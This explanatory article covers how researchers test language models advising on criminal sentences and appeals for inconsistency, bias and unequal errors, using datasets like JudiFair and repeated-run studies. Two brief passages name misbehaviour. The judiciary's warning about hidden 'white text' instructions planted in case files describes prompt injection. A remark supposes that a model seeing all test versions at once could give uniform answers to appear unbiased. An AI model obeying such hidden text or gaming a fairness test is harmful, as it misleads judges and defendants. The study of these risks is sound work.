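# Bias, unequal errors and inconsistent answers when language models advise on court cases

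## Language models in judicial decisions and three questions about fairness

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of existing writing. Some judges already have access to such programs. The Law Gazette reported that judges in England and Wales have one on their computers. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, Brazil's rules let judges use AI for support but leave them responsible for the final decision. Researchers give models case files, ask for a verdict or a sentence, and check whether the answers are fair. "Fair" can mean at least three things, and a model can be fair in two of these senses but not the third.

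### What a model does with a case file

In an invented burglary case, a man climbs through the back window of an empty house one afternoon and leaves with a laptop and some jewellery. Police arrest him the next day. He pleads guilty, and he has one earlier conviction for theft. The file also records that he belongs to ethnic group A, because the arrest form has a box for it. The judge gives him 24 months.

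Suppose a clerk had pasted that file into a language model and typed a question underneath. The program splits the text into small pieces, computes from all of them how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a legal database. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for England and Wales, warns judges that the result is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer". The computation uses everything in the file, including the box on the arrest form.

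A judge can ask a language model for different amounts of help. The smallest request is to summarise several hundred pages of statements in two. The model can also look for statutes and earlier cases, draft the judgment once the judge has decided, or propose the verdict and the length of the sentence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary considers summarising potentially useful, provided someone checks the summary, but recommends against using the public chatbots available in October 2025 for legal research or legal analysis. Judges must in any case read the underlying documents themselves.

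Fairness tests mostly examine the proposed outcome, because sentence lengths are easy to compare. Milder kinds of help can also do harm. If a summary leaves out the guilty plea, the burglar's sentence may be several months longer, even though the model wasn't asked to propose one.

### Predicting a decision and making one

What a court will do and what it should do are questions that can have different right answers. A good forecast can rest entirely on facts that no court could give as a reason for its decision. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveyed 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions. It describes one predictor, by Chen and Eagel, that reached up to 79% accuracy with the help of data on the weather and news trends. If judges were harsher on hot days, the temperature would help predict their decisions, but they would still be wrong to take it into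 account. *The Judge Variable* (2025) cites a 2020 study that predicted outcomes from extra-legal factors alone, meaning facts about the parties, the judge or the proceedings that should not affect the outcome in law.

Much of this research does not forecast anything either. Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of the 171 papers used data suitable for predicting a decision. Most of the others used the "facts" section of a finished judgment, which judges write after or while deciding the case, and which tends to contain the facts that fit the result. In one experiment on the European Court of Human Rights, the best model scored 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments and 0.64 on facts available beforehand, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Fairness tests that take their case files from published judgments share some of this problem, because the model is given a tidier account of the case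 than the judge heard.

Suppose, though, that a predictor really is right about 80% of burglaries, and its output for this one is "prison". Bex and Prakken argue in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* that the judge still cannot conclude that a sensible colleague would very probably send this man to prison. The 80% describes the whole class of cases that the predictor handles, and the judge knows much more about this case than that it belongs to that class. They compare this to guessing the nationality of a man called Giovanni. If 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian, then he is probably Italian, but that conclusion no longer follows once you learn that his surname is Dutch.

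Bex and Prakken grant that there is a serious argument for always following a predictor. If research showed that judges who did so made fewer mistakes in the long run, a legal system whose priority was a low overall error rate would have no reason in principle to refuse. Banks lend money on this logic, although the individual borrower would like the bank to consider her actual circumstances. Bex and Prakken think most legal procedure exists to give litigants that individual consideration. The disagreement is therefore about what courts are for, which cannot be settled by accuracy figures. Medvedeva and McBride take the firmer position that judges should not use such systems to decide cases, or even to check a decision they are about to make.

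A language model blurs the distinction between what a burglar should get and what burglars have got, because it answers both questions in the same fluent prose. Its training text probably contains many reports of what courts did, so when the clerk asks what sentence the burglar should get, the answer may largely repeat what courts gave burglars in the past.

### Like cases and irrelevant facts

The obvious standard for a proposed decision is that courts should treat like cases alike, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Plato and Aristotle. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* repeats the usual complaint that this idea is empty until somebody specifies which similarities count. For a court, the applicable law largely determines which ones do. *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, an essay on equality before the law, quotes the jurist Hans Kelsen's version of the idea, that courts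 should make no distinction the law does not make.

The essay gives the example of a court that adds 25% to the prison term of everyone with some property P. This is fair if P is premeditation and the law treats premeditation as grounds for that much more punishment. If P is having particular parents, the same increase is a textbook case of inequality before the law. In the burglary file, "group A" is like parentage. Changing it to "group B" produces a legally equivalent file, because the law does not allow group membership to affect the outcome. If the guilty plea is removed instead, the two files are no longer equivalent, and a different sentence may be right.

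How bad is it if two equivalent files get different answers and both answers are defensible? In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) imagines an armed robbery for which anything from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate. One robber has already received 10 years. The next, whose case is identical in every relevant respect, gets 12. He cannot complain that 12 is too many, but he can ask why he got more than the other man, and he may well suspect prejudice. Marmor thinks uniform sentences have some value as protection against that suspicion, but not much, partly because a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. That reason is weaker when researchers test a language model, because they wrote both files and know there is no other difference to find.

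Consistency is also easy to achieve. Bex and Prakken point out that a legal system could guarantee it by giving every judge the same predictor and requiring them all to follow its predictions. Every judge would then decide a given case the same way, but the decisions could all be wrong.

### Why the same file can get two answers

A language model may give different answers about the same case file, which complicates any test of fairness. The program computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one, usually partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance is involved. If *p* is the probability of a word at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the program raises each *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if "24" has a probability of 60% and "26" has 40% at temperature 1, then at a temperature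 of 0.5 the program squares both figures to get 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling it picks "24" about 69% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the program almost always picks "24".

In practice, even a temperature of 0 does not remove all the variation. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers using its Claude models, warns that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". On several recent models, users cannot change the temperature at all. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* restricts the setting to requests with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. To find out how consistent such a model is, a user has to run the same case file many times and count how often each answer appears.

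Repeat instability means that a model gives different answers to exactly the same text, and the repeat baseline is the rate at which this happens. If 14% of recommended sentences change when the clerk asks again with the same text, then a 15% change rate after swapping "group A" for "group B" is no evidence that the model reacts to ethnicity.

### Three questions about one burglary

The clerk now makes a second copy of the burglary file, replacing "group A" with "group B" and changing nothing else. This copy is a counterfactual prompt, used to test the first question, **whether the answer changes when nothing relevant has changed**. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) sets the same standard for human judges, who should make the same decision when they have the same information. If the model's output is 24 months for one copy and 26 for the other, the model has failed on this file.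 Inconsistency is the share of files on which the two answers differ, whichever copy gets the longer sentence.

**Does the answer shift in one direction for a group?** A model is biased if its answers for a group tend to shift in the same direction across many files. One burglary case can't show this, because the extra two months for group B might be a fluke that reverses on the next file.

**Are the errors larger for one group than for the other?** Answering this remaining question requires something outside the model to measure against, such as the sentence that a court imposed. Only the size of each error matters, so a model that is 12 months too harsh on one defendant and 12 months too lenient on the next has made two errors of 12 months. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, use the term "imbalanced inaccuracy" for larger errors in one group. They distinguish it from bias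 with a made-up model that gives men 100 months and women 200 where the court gave both 150. That model is flagrantly biased, but its errors are the same size for both groups.

Three hypothetical models show that the three questions can have different answers. The first two models each receive two copies of each of 100 burglary files. In every case, the court had imposed a sentence of 24 months.

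The erratic model gives group A 22 months and group B 26 in half of the files, and the reverse in the other half. Repeated runs on the same text produce identical answers, so the differences are not due to chance. Every answer depends on the irrelevant word, yet both groups average 24 months and every answer is off by 2 months.

The slanted model gives 24 months to both copies of 90 of the 100 files. In five files, it gives the group A copy 18 months and the group B copy 24. In the other five, it gives group A 24 months and group B 30. All ten changes favour group A. If each change were equally likely to favour either group, all ten would favour the same group about once in 500 tries. The overall change rate still looks like ordinary noise, because asking again also changes about ten answers in a hundred. The average error is the same for both groups, at 0.3 months.

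(This model passes the first test only because the test allows for the repeat baseline. A model whose answer never changed at all between the two copies could not be biased in this sense, since a shift is a kind of change.)

The blunt model recommends 24 months for every burglary, whatever the file contains, so changing the defendant's group doesn't change the output. But real burglaries differ. In four other cases, the court gave two defendants from group A 23 and 25 months, and two from group B 12 and 36 months. The model is off by 1 month for each defendant in group A and by 12 months for each in group B, even though its average sentence for each group matches the court's.

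| Invented model | Answers that change when the group changes | Average sentence, A / B | Average error, A / B | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 100 of 100 (repeat baseline 0) | 24 / 24 months | 2 / 2 months | Inconsistency |
| Slanted | 10 of 100 (repeat baseline about 10) | 23.7 / 24.3 months | 0.3 / 0.3 months | Bias |
| Blunt | None | 24 / 24 months | 1 / 12 months | Imbalanced inaccuracy |

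Swapping "A" for "B" in a case file would never expose the blunt model's unequal errors, because the model gives both copies the same answer and both are compared with the same court sentence. Only a comparison between different real cases can reveal them. But that comparison measures errors against what a judge did, and predicting that is different from deciding what the sentence should be. If courts punish group B too severely, a model that copies them will look accurate, and a model that treats the groups equally will appear to make larger errors for group B.

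### What older risk scores did not do

Courts faced versions of these questions before language models. A statistical risk score uses a fixed list of facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier convictions, to estimate the chance of another offence. The dispute over COMPAS, a score used in American courts, was largely about unequal errors. Hu and colleagues trace their third measure partly to a 2016 report on that score.

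The first question hardly came up, because a fixed formula returns the same score for the same entries. Its designers could also choose the entries. If they left out ethnicity, changing a defendant's ethnicity could not directly change the score, although other entries, such as an address, might still partly reflect it.

A language model given a case file receives names, dialect in a witness statement, the order of the arguments and the quality of the lawyer's prose all together, not as a list of separate inputs. Deleting the box on the arrest form leaves most of that information in place. Bex and Prakken noted that earlier programs that worked from text could miss a small change of wording that matters a great deal in law, or react to one that has no legal importance. Free text can also be tampered with. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns of "white text", instructions that someone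 hides in a document in white letters on a white page, so that the software reads them without the judge seeing them.

The output has also changed, because a risk score is a number for which the judge has to supply reasons, while a language model can recommend a sentence and give reasons for it. Bex and Prakken thought that if a predictor had anything useful to offer a judge, it would be its explanation, provided that the explanation gave legal grounds and experts had tested its quality. Fluent prose is a poor substitute for that test. The model could write equally respectable paragraphs supporting 24 months for the burglar and 26, citing his earlier conviction both times and his ethnicity in neither. A judge who has one file and sees one answer has no other answer to compare it with.

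## How legally equivalent test cases are made

Swapping "group A" for "group B" in one invented burglary file takes a few seconds, but making such changes to a thousand real judgments, for dozens of different facts, involves many small decisions about wording and law. Some of those decisions affect what the test measures. Hu and colleagues made a collection of judgments altered in this way, called JudiFair, and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

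JudiFair starts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. It covers 65 "labels", which are facts that should not affect the sentence, with 161 possible values in total. The defendant's gender is one label, and "female" is one of its three values. Hu and colleagues report 177,100 case texts, which is exactly 1,100 times 161, so the figure seems to count every judgment in every version, including some that they later excluded. All of these texts are therefore versions of the same 1,100 real cases, which is still a respectable number.

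### From a judgment to a set of versions

The judgments come from an earlier dataset, *LEEC* (Xue, Kong and colleagues, 2023), for which law students recorded facts about the defendants, victims and crimes in 15,831 Chinese criminal judgments. The later version, *LEEC for Judicial Fairness* (2024), has 15,919. In about a quarter of the judgments, the students also marked the words that revealed each fact. When two students worked on the same judgment, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

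To decide which facts to record, Xue and colleagues read 178 quantitative studies from Chinese law journals, mostly about what influences sentences. They included household registration, the official record of where a person permanently lives, because research had found that being a migrant from the countryside affects sentencing in China. This is some evidence that the dataset's labels matter to human judges.

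Only 13 of JudiFair's labels come from there. Hu and colleagues added the rest, many of which are facts that Chinese judgments normally leave out, such as the defendant's sexual orientation or the judge's religion. They classify each label as "substance" if it concerns the crime, the defendant or the victim, and as "procedure" if it concerns the court, the lawyers or the trial. They also classify each label as demographic or non-demographic.

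| | Demographic | Non-demographic |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (25 labels) | Defendant's or victim's gender, ethnicity, age, education, religion | Season, time of day and place of the crime |
| Procedure (40 labels) | Gender, ethnicity, age or savings of the defence lawyer, prosecutor or judge | Level of court, one judge or a panel, length of the trial, restrictions on the defendant before trial |

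Extra-legal factors can also come from outside the courtroom. *LLM Safety in Judicial AI* (Xie, He and colleagues) adds social media sentiment to labour disputes to see whether public pressure changes the outcome.

Hu and colleagues use the term "trigger sentence" for the sentence that states the fact they want to change. In the burglary file it might be "Defendant is male." They searched each judgment for the exact wording that the earlier annotators had marked. Where that failed, a language model looked for a passage with the same meaning and experts checked what it found. They could infer some facts, such as a court's level from its name. They then wrote one version of the case for each value of the fact, so the burglary file becomes three texts, with a male, a female and a non-binary defendant. If the judgment never mentioned the fact, they had to add the trigger sentence.

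The model receives each version in a separate request. If it received all three together, it could detect that only the gender differs and give the same sentence each time to appear unbiased.

### What the prompt asks for

Hu and colleagues give the model the same instructions with every version. They tell it to ignore its identity as an AI and act as a judge who knows Chinese law. If the file does not mention a sentencing factor, such as surrender or remorse, the model must assume it is absent. The answer must follow a fixed format that gives the crime, whether the defendant is guilty, the type of sentence and its length in months. The instructions also state the legal maximum for a fixed prison term, which is 15 years for one crime and 25 for several.

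Asking the model for a prison sentence in months reveals small effects, such as a change from 24 months to 26, that would be hidden if it could answer only "prison" or "no prison". But life and death sentences have no number of months, so the model leaves that field empty for them.

The instructions include a sample answer, 180 months for intentional homicide, to show the format. Every version of a case contains this sample, so it can't by itself explain why a woman gets a different sentence from a man. But it might raise all the sentences the model gives, including those for burglary, which would affect comparisons with the sentences that courts imposed.

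The instructions also forbid any explanation. This keeps a very large number of answers short and easy to process, but the model must give a number without first working through the case in writing, and researchers can't tell whether it misread an inserted sentence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning might reduce bias, but they did not test it systematically. Most of their models were small or medium-sized and not built to reason at length. A judge who asks a current chatbot about a burglary will usually get several paragraphs along with the number, so JudiFair tests shorter answers than the judge would see.

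### When a fact stops being irrelevant

Whether a fact is legally irrelevant depends on the offence. The defendant's occupation label has three values: farmer, worker and unemployed. In the burglary file, changing "worker" to "farmer" should make no difference, because the man climbed through the same window and took the same laptop.

Hu and colleagues leave out "duty crimes", such as bribery and embezzlement by officials, when they test occupation or education, because changing these details can make two versions of a case legally different. For example, if an official took 200,000 yuan to approve a building permit and "Defendant is a farmer" replaces the line about his job, the file describes a man who took money for a permit he had no power to grant. A model that gave both versions the same sentence would be making a mistake. For similar reasons, they test the defendant's age only between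 18 and 74, because Chinese law has special rules for younger and older defendants, and the victim's age only between 18 and 59.

These exclusions probably miss some cases. According to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Sentencing Guidelines for Sex Crimes Against Minors* (2023), Chinese courts must punish a person more severely for having sex with a girl if that person has special duties. A teacher's duties towards a pupil are the obvious example. If the sample contains such a teacher, changing his occupation to farmer removes a legal reason for a longer sentence, but the exclusions for occupation cover only duty crimes. Savings have no exclusions, although in an embezzlement case a million yuan in the defendant's account looks a lot like the missing money.

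A few cases like these would not overturn a result based on hundreds of judgments, but the problem returns whenever somebody extends the test. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) offers a toolkit that lets people without programming skills run the JudiFair tests and add their own labels. Anyone who adds a label has to work out for each offence whether the new fact is irrelevant.

### Court level and detention as clues

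Some of the procedural labels are harder to defend. Under the National People's Congress' *Criminal Procedure Law of China* (2018), primary courts try ordinary crimes, while intermediate courts try crimes punishable by life imprisonment or death, along with terrorism and state security cases. So saying that an intermediate court is hearing the burglary suggests that the crime involved something serious that the file leaves out. The type of defence lawyer can also be a clue, because legal aid must provide a lawyer for any defendant who has none and could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death.

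Other labels suggest milder cases. The National People's Congress (2018) amended the same law to create an expedited procedure for defendants who plead guilty, agree to a fast trial and face no more than about three years in prison. A single judge hears such a case, normally finishes it within 10 days and must announce the judgment in court. JudiFair has separate labels for a single judge, a short trial and an immediate judgment, and each suggests a minor offence and a guilty plea. Pretrial restrictions on the defendant are also informative, because officials must consider the nature and circumstances of the crime when deciding on detention.

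Higher courts hear more serious cases, and Hu and colleagues want to find out whether models have learned from judgments to give longer sentences when a higher court hears the case. The argument for calling a longer sentence unfair is that the sentence should depend on what the defendant did, which is the same in every version. The instructions strengthen this argument because they tell the model to treat unmentioned sentencing factors as absent, so it should not infer aggravating facts from the level of the court.

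Still, a longer sentence from a higher court is weaker evidence of unfairness than a longer sentence for an ethnic minority, because the model may be drawing a sensible inference from the court level, though it was told not to. This affects how to read JudiFair's results, since court level and pre-trial restrictions were two of the labels with the most bias.

### Contradictions and ambiguous sentences

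Changing one sentence in a real judgment can make it contradict the rest. When Hu and colleagues insert a sentence about the season, time or place of the crime, they add an instruction that it "shall prevail" over any different description. If a burglary took place in January, the winter version agrees with the rest of the judgment, while the spring, summer and autumn versions contradict it. Either the season or the contradiction could then cause a different answer.

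Over many judgments, a trigger sentence that gives the wrong season should do limited damage to a test for bias, because each season will sometimes be wrong and the effects should roughly cancel out, but they don't cancel out in a count of how often the answer changes. Gender may be a problem for both measures. Only the trigger sentence varies, so "Defendant is female" leaves the burglar's name and any mention of his wife unchanged. If most defendants in the sample are men, the female version will contradict the file much more often than the male one.

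JudiFair's wording would not identify the defendant in a case with several. Its trigger sentences refer only to "Defendant", and its prompt asks for the sentence of "the defendant". In the dataset that supplied the judgments, 34% of cases had more than one defendant, so about 370 of the 1,100 judgments would be ambiguous unless Hu and colleagues removed such cases. A model might attach the new gender to one defendant in one version and sentence a different defendant in another. Xue and colleagues linked every personal characteristic to a particular defendant to avoid this ambiguity.

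Labels about the judge are ambiguous because the prompt has already made the model the judge. "Presiding judge is a Buddhist" may therefore describe the character the model is supposed to play. If the answer changes, the model may be imitating what it predicts a Buddhist judge would do, which is different from being unfair to a defendant because of who the judge is.

### Plain labels, described circumstances and names

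A plain sentence reads naturally when it states a fact that Chinese judgments often record, such as gender. "Defendant has no savings" would seem out of place in a burglary file, and a reader may conclude that it is supposed to matter. The alternative version, in which the burglar has a million yuan, is even odder. A model's response to these sentences may therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat a defendant whose poverty emerges from an ordinary file.

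In *JUDICIOUS*, Dai and Lin took 55 real Chinese cases covering 11 charges, had language models write another 495 similar ones, and made 13 altered versions of each. For gender, age and sexual orientation, they added a label. For wealth and appearance, they used descriptions instead of a label, which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote and they screened by hand. For example, the poor defendant lives in a remote village where a flood destroyed the family's home and crops, while the rich one owns several businesses and takes luxurious trips abroad.

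These descriptions are more natural, but they change more than one thing. The flood makes the defendant unlucky as well as poor, and a judge might feel sympathy for a flood victim of any income. One "ugly" description is of someone so emaciated that their bones stand out, which sounds like illness. Dai and Lin also compare each altered case with an original that has no added description, so some of the difference could come from adding any sentence. They include an "average" description for both wealth and appearance, which helps to separate the effect of adding a sentence from the effect of what it says. JudiFair's sentences are blunt, but they have the same form in every version.

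A plain label such as "Defendant is from an ethnic minority" makes it easier to know which fact caused a change in the model's answer, while an indirect cue such as a name or dialect gives a better idea of what would happen in practice. A model that has learned to avoid open discrimination can easily recognise the label as sensitive and ignore it, but it may still respond to a name, which is closer to how ethnicity appears in many real files. It could therefore pass the test with labels and fail it with names. But a Uyghur name also suggests a region and probably a religion, and a name may not suggest what the researcher intended. Dialect is even harder to control, because rewriting a witness statement in dialect can alter its meaning or make the witness seem less educated.

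### Appeals on which the judges disagreed

To measure repeat instability, a researcher can use the same text every time instead of altered versions. Identical texts are legally equivalent, so nobody has to argue that the differences between them are irrelevant. The difficulty is finding questions hard enough to be interesting.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which two judges voted one way and the third dissented. Each case comes with two carefully written opinions that reach opposite results, so either answer is at least arguable. They removed very short decisions, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also removed disputes under state law, which varies by state. About 13,000 decisions since 1950 meet their conditions,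 enough for a larger test.

OpenAI's model o1 then condensed each decision into five paragraphs, three with the facts and one with the strongest arguments for each side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told o1 to present both sides with equal strength and give no hint of who won. The condensed cases average 665 words. Unlike JudiFair, which bans explanation, this test requires models to reason step by step about which party should prevail, and they are then prompted again for a clear choice.

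O1 also changed the names of people and organisations, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Renaming removes the easiest clue, but a model could still recognise a case from an unusual set of facts. This seems not to have happened much, since the three main models agreed with the court in 54%, 53% and 46% of their answers. Models that remembered the winners would have done much better than chance.

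(JudiFair uses published judgments too, and there recall would tend to hide a problem. A model that remembered the burglar's real sentence could repeat it for every version, and would look perfectly consistent.)

When o1 summarises a case, it may drop the fact that persuaded the majority, and the court's answer may then no longer be the best answer to the shortened question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that the models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, far more often than they agreed with the court. They suggest that the summaries may tilt each question towards one side, or that the models may have learned from similar legal texts. These figures can't separate the two explanations, but having people write some of the summaries would begin to.

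A summary that favors one side matters most when researchers use the court's decision to judge whether an answer is correct. It matters less when they measure how often a model changes its answer across repeated runs, because the model sees the same text each time. The instruction to give both sides equal strength is a bigger problem for that measurement. If o1 strengthened one side's weak argument, it made the question closer than it was in the real case, and a model may change its answer more often than it would with the original briefs. The cases were also chosen for being difficult, so the share of them on which a model changes its answer is a poor guide to how often it would do so in an ordinary burglary case.

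## How often the answer changes: repeated runs and irrelevant facts

A language model often sides with different parties when asked about the same appeal more than once. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested three models on condensed versions of 500 appeals that had split real judges. They sent each case to each model 20 times with identical text, which makes 10,000 answers per model. They set the temperature to 0 and chose the other settings to reduce randomness. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still sided with each party at least once on 10.6% of the cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 43.0% and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

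### The same appeal twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define a model's stability on a case as the share of runs that return the more common answer:

stability = (runs giving the most common answer) / (all runs)

If 14 of 20 runs favour one party and 6 favour the other, stability is 14/20, or 70%. It can't fall below 50% when there are only two possible answers. A model counts as unstable on a case if its stability is below 100%, so a 19-to-1 split counts the same as a 10-to-10 split.

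This makes it easy to misread the 43.0% for GPT-4o as the chance that a lawyer who asks the same question twice will get two different answers. If a share *p* of all runs on a case favours one party, that chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 9.5% for a 19–1 split, 42% for 14–6 and 50% for an even split. The average over all 500 cases depends on how evenly the answers split in the unstable cases. The table gives this average for the two extremes.

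| Model | Cases with both answers in 20 runs | Chance that two runs differ, if all those cases split 19–1 | Same chance, if they all split 10–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 5% | 25% |

The true figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are probably some way below those in the right-hand column, because a disproportionate number of their unstable cases had stability just under 100%. Claude's few unstable cases were spread more evenly between close and lopsided splits.

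Twenty runs also miss some instability. If a model gives the minority answer 5% of the time, the chance of never seeing it in 20 runs is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs. The share of cases that count as unstable can only go up with more runs, so a model will look steadier after 5 runs than after 20.

The models mostly wavered on different cases. If each model's instability were independent of the others', about 11.5 of the 500 cases would have been unstable for all three, and the actual number was 24. The correlations between the models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This counts somewhat against the view that models waver because the law is evenly balanced, since they would then be expected to waver on the same close cases. However, two models could also weigh the same arguments differently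 and so find different cases close.

The length of the question also explained little of the instability. Only Gemini was slightly less stable on longer questions. But all the questions were between 439 and 963 words long, so this result is little help in predicting how stable the models would be with a file of several hundred pages.

OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave both answers on 14 (28%) of the 50 cases that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tried. With so few cases, the margin of error is plus or minus 12 percentage points. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme still concluded that o1 was probably more stable than GPT-4o, which is a little surprising, since users cannot lower o1's temperature from 1. They suggest that deeper reasoning may reach the same conclusion more reliably, or that OpenAI may run the two models differently on its servers, but nobody outside the company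 could test which explanation is right.

### Opposite answers, both legally sound

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which one model had decided the same case both ways. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in them. The model had given the arguments different weight in different runs.

One case that all three models decided both ways was about free speech in business. Under the legal test, a restriction must be "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. When a model upheld the restriction, it found that the restriction met this test, and when it ruled the other way, it found the opposite. The test is vague enough that either conclusion is defensible. A judge could therefore check every step of a single answer and find nothing to object to, and would see the inconsistency only by running the question again.

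Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a difficult child custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. The comparison is a bit harsh, since the models give reasons that a lawyer would accept. Experienced judges also disagreed on these cases, so picking the same winner in all 20 runs would suggest more certainty than the law supports.

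The stronger complaint is that someone who asks only once never learns how close the question was. A judge would learn more from a report that 14 of 20 runs favoured the employer than from either of the two confident opinions. A majority vote over the runs would produce a steadier answer, but it would still hide how close the question was unless the judge also saw the count.

### Why temperature 0 leaves some variation

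Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only guess why answers still vary at a temperature of 0, because the companies do not disclose how they run their models. They suspected the order in which the computer adds numbers, small differences between the servers that handle requests, and the way a service divides work among processors.

The order of addition matters because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions.

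*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the change in order from one request to the next mainly to the varying load on the server. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes its main finding. A service processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the computer carries out the sums. Which side the model picks in an appeal may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

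Most of these rounding differences have no effect. But when two possible next words are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and every later word is then computed from a different text. The models in the appeals test wrote a long legal analysis before naming a winner, which probably gave them many chances to diverge in this way.

Setting the temperature to 0 is still worthwhile, though it helps some models more than others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this on a non-legal task, in which models graded other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still gave varying verdicts on 7 of 29 questions, with a 50% rate of change on one of them.

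A model's operator can also change its answers without changing the temperature or the text. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared kinds of hardware and levels of numerical precision. In a task that flags patient encounters in a diabetes dataset, running a small language model with coarser, 8-bit numbers changed 822 decisions. Some of those changes occurred because the model flagged a different number of encounters overall. With the number of flags held fixed, 464 decisions still changed. The overall statistics would look exactly the same, because 232 encounters gained a flag and 232 lost one.

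A model's accuracy score can stay nearly the same even when its answers to individual questions change. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) gave standard multiple-choice tests to 26 small and medium-sized models, repeating each test ten times. Each model's total score barely changed between repetitions, but models with almost identical scores differed widely in how often they gave the same answer to the same question. Small models were consistent on only about 50% to 80% of questions. A court that tested a model once and found that it agreed with 80% of past judgments would not know whether the model would agree with the same judgments in a second test.

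### Do newer models repeat themselves more reliably?

Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 all date from 2024, and the best evidence on current models comes from outside law. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 models evaluate short texts and sent every request twice without changing it. In one task the models answer yes or no to whether a statement is true, and in another they rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of repeated requests that produced the same answer, for five recent models and one small model from 2024.

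| Model | Yes or no | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 90.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.8% | 67.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The oldest and smallest model in this table is the most consistent, so newer models are not always steadier. The drop between the two columns probably matters more for courts, because all five recent models changed their answers more often with five options than with two. A prison sentence in months has a couple of hundred options, so a model that rarely changes its answer about guilt might still give a different sentence quite often.

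Even a model that repeats its answers exactly may be unreliable. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5-9B, a small recent model, on 30 points about legal contracts. The model gave the same answers when researchers repeated a request unchanged. When they altered how the request was set up, between 6 and 24 of 90 answers changed, depending on the alteration. On 4 of the 30 points, the model gave the same wrong answer all 12 times.

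### Changing one irrelevant fact

JudiFair, the collection of altered Chinese judgments, goes a step further by changing a fact as well as asking again. Hu and colleagues work out the share of changed answers for each label and then average these shares:

inconsistency = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of labels, *p* is the share of judgments in which a given label changes the answer, and *w* is the number of judgments usable for that label. The formula needs weights because some labels exclude certain crimes. If the answer changes in 10% of 1,100 judgments for gender and 20% of 900 judgments for occupation, the inconsistency over the two labels is (110 + 180) / 2,000, or 14.5%.

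At a temperature of 0, the inconsistency scores of the 15 models that Hu and colleagues tested ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B. Thirteen were below 22%. The other high score, 55.1%, belonged to a version of DeepSeek R1, a model built to reason at length. Reasoning seemed to make o1 more consistent, but it did not do the same for R1 here. However, the two tests are very different, and each of these results comes from a single model.

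The median model scored 17.3%, which means that a typical model changed its answer in about one case in six.

Hu and colleagues' published summary of these results doesn't match their table. They write that the average inconsistency is "over 15%", and that this means around 18% of judgments lead to different outputs, but the table gives an average of 20.6%. Leaving out the two extreme models lowers that average to 15.0%, so the "over 15%" figure may describe an earlier and smaller set of models. The general picture is the same either way, but the table is the better source for a single number.

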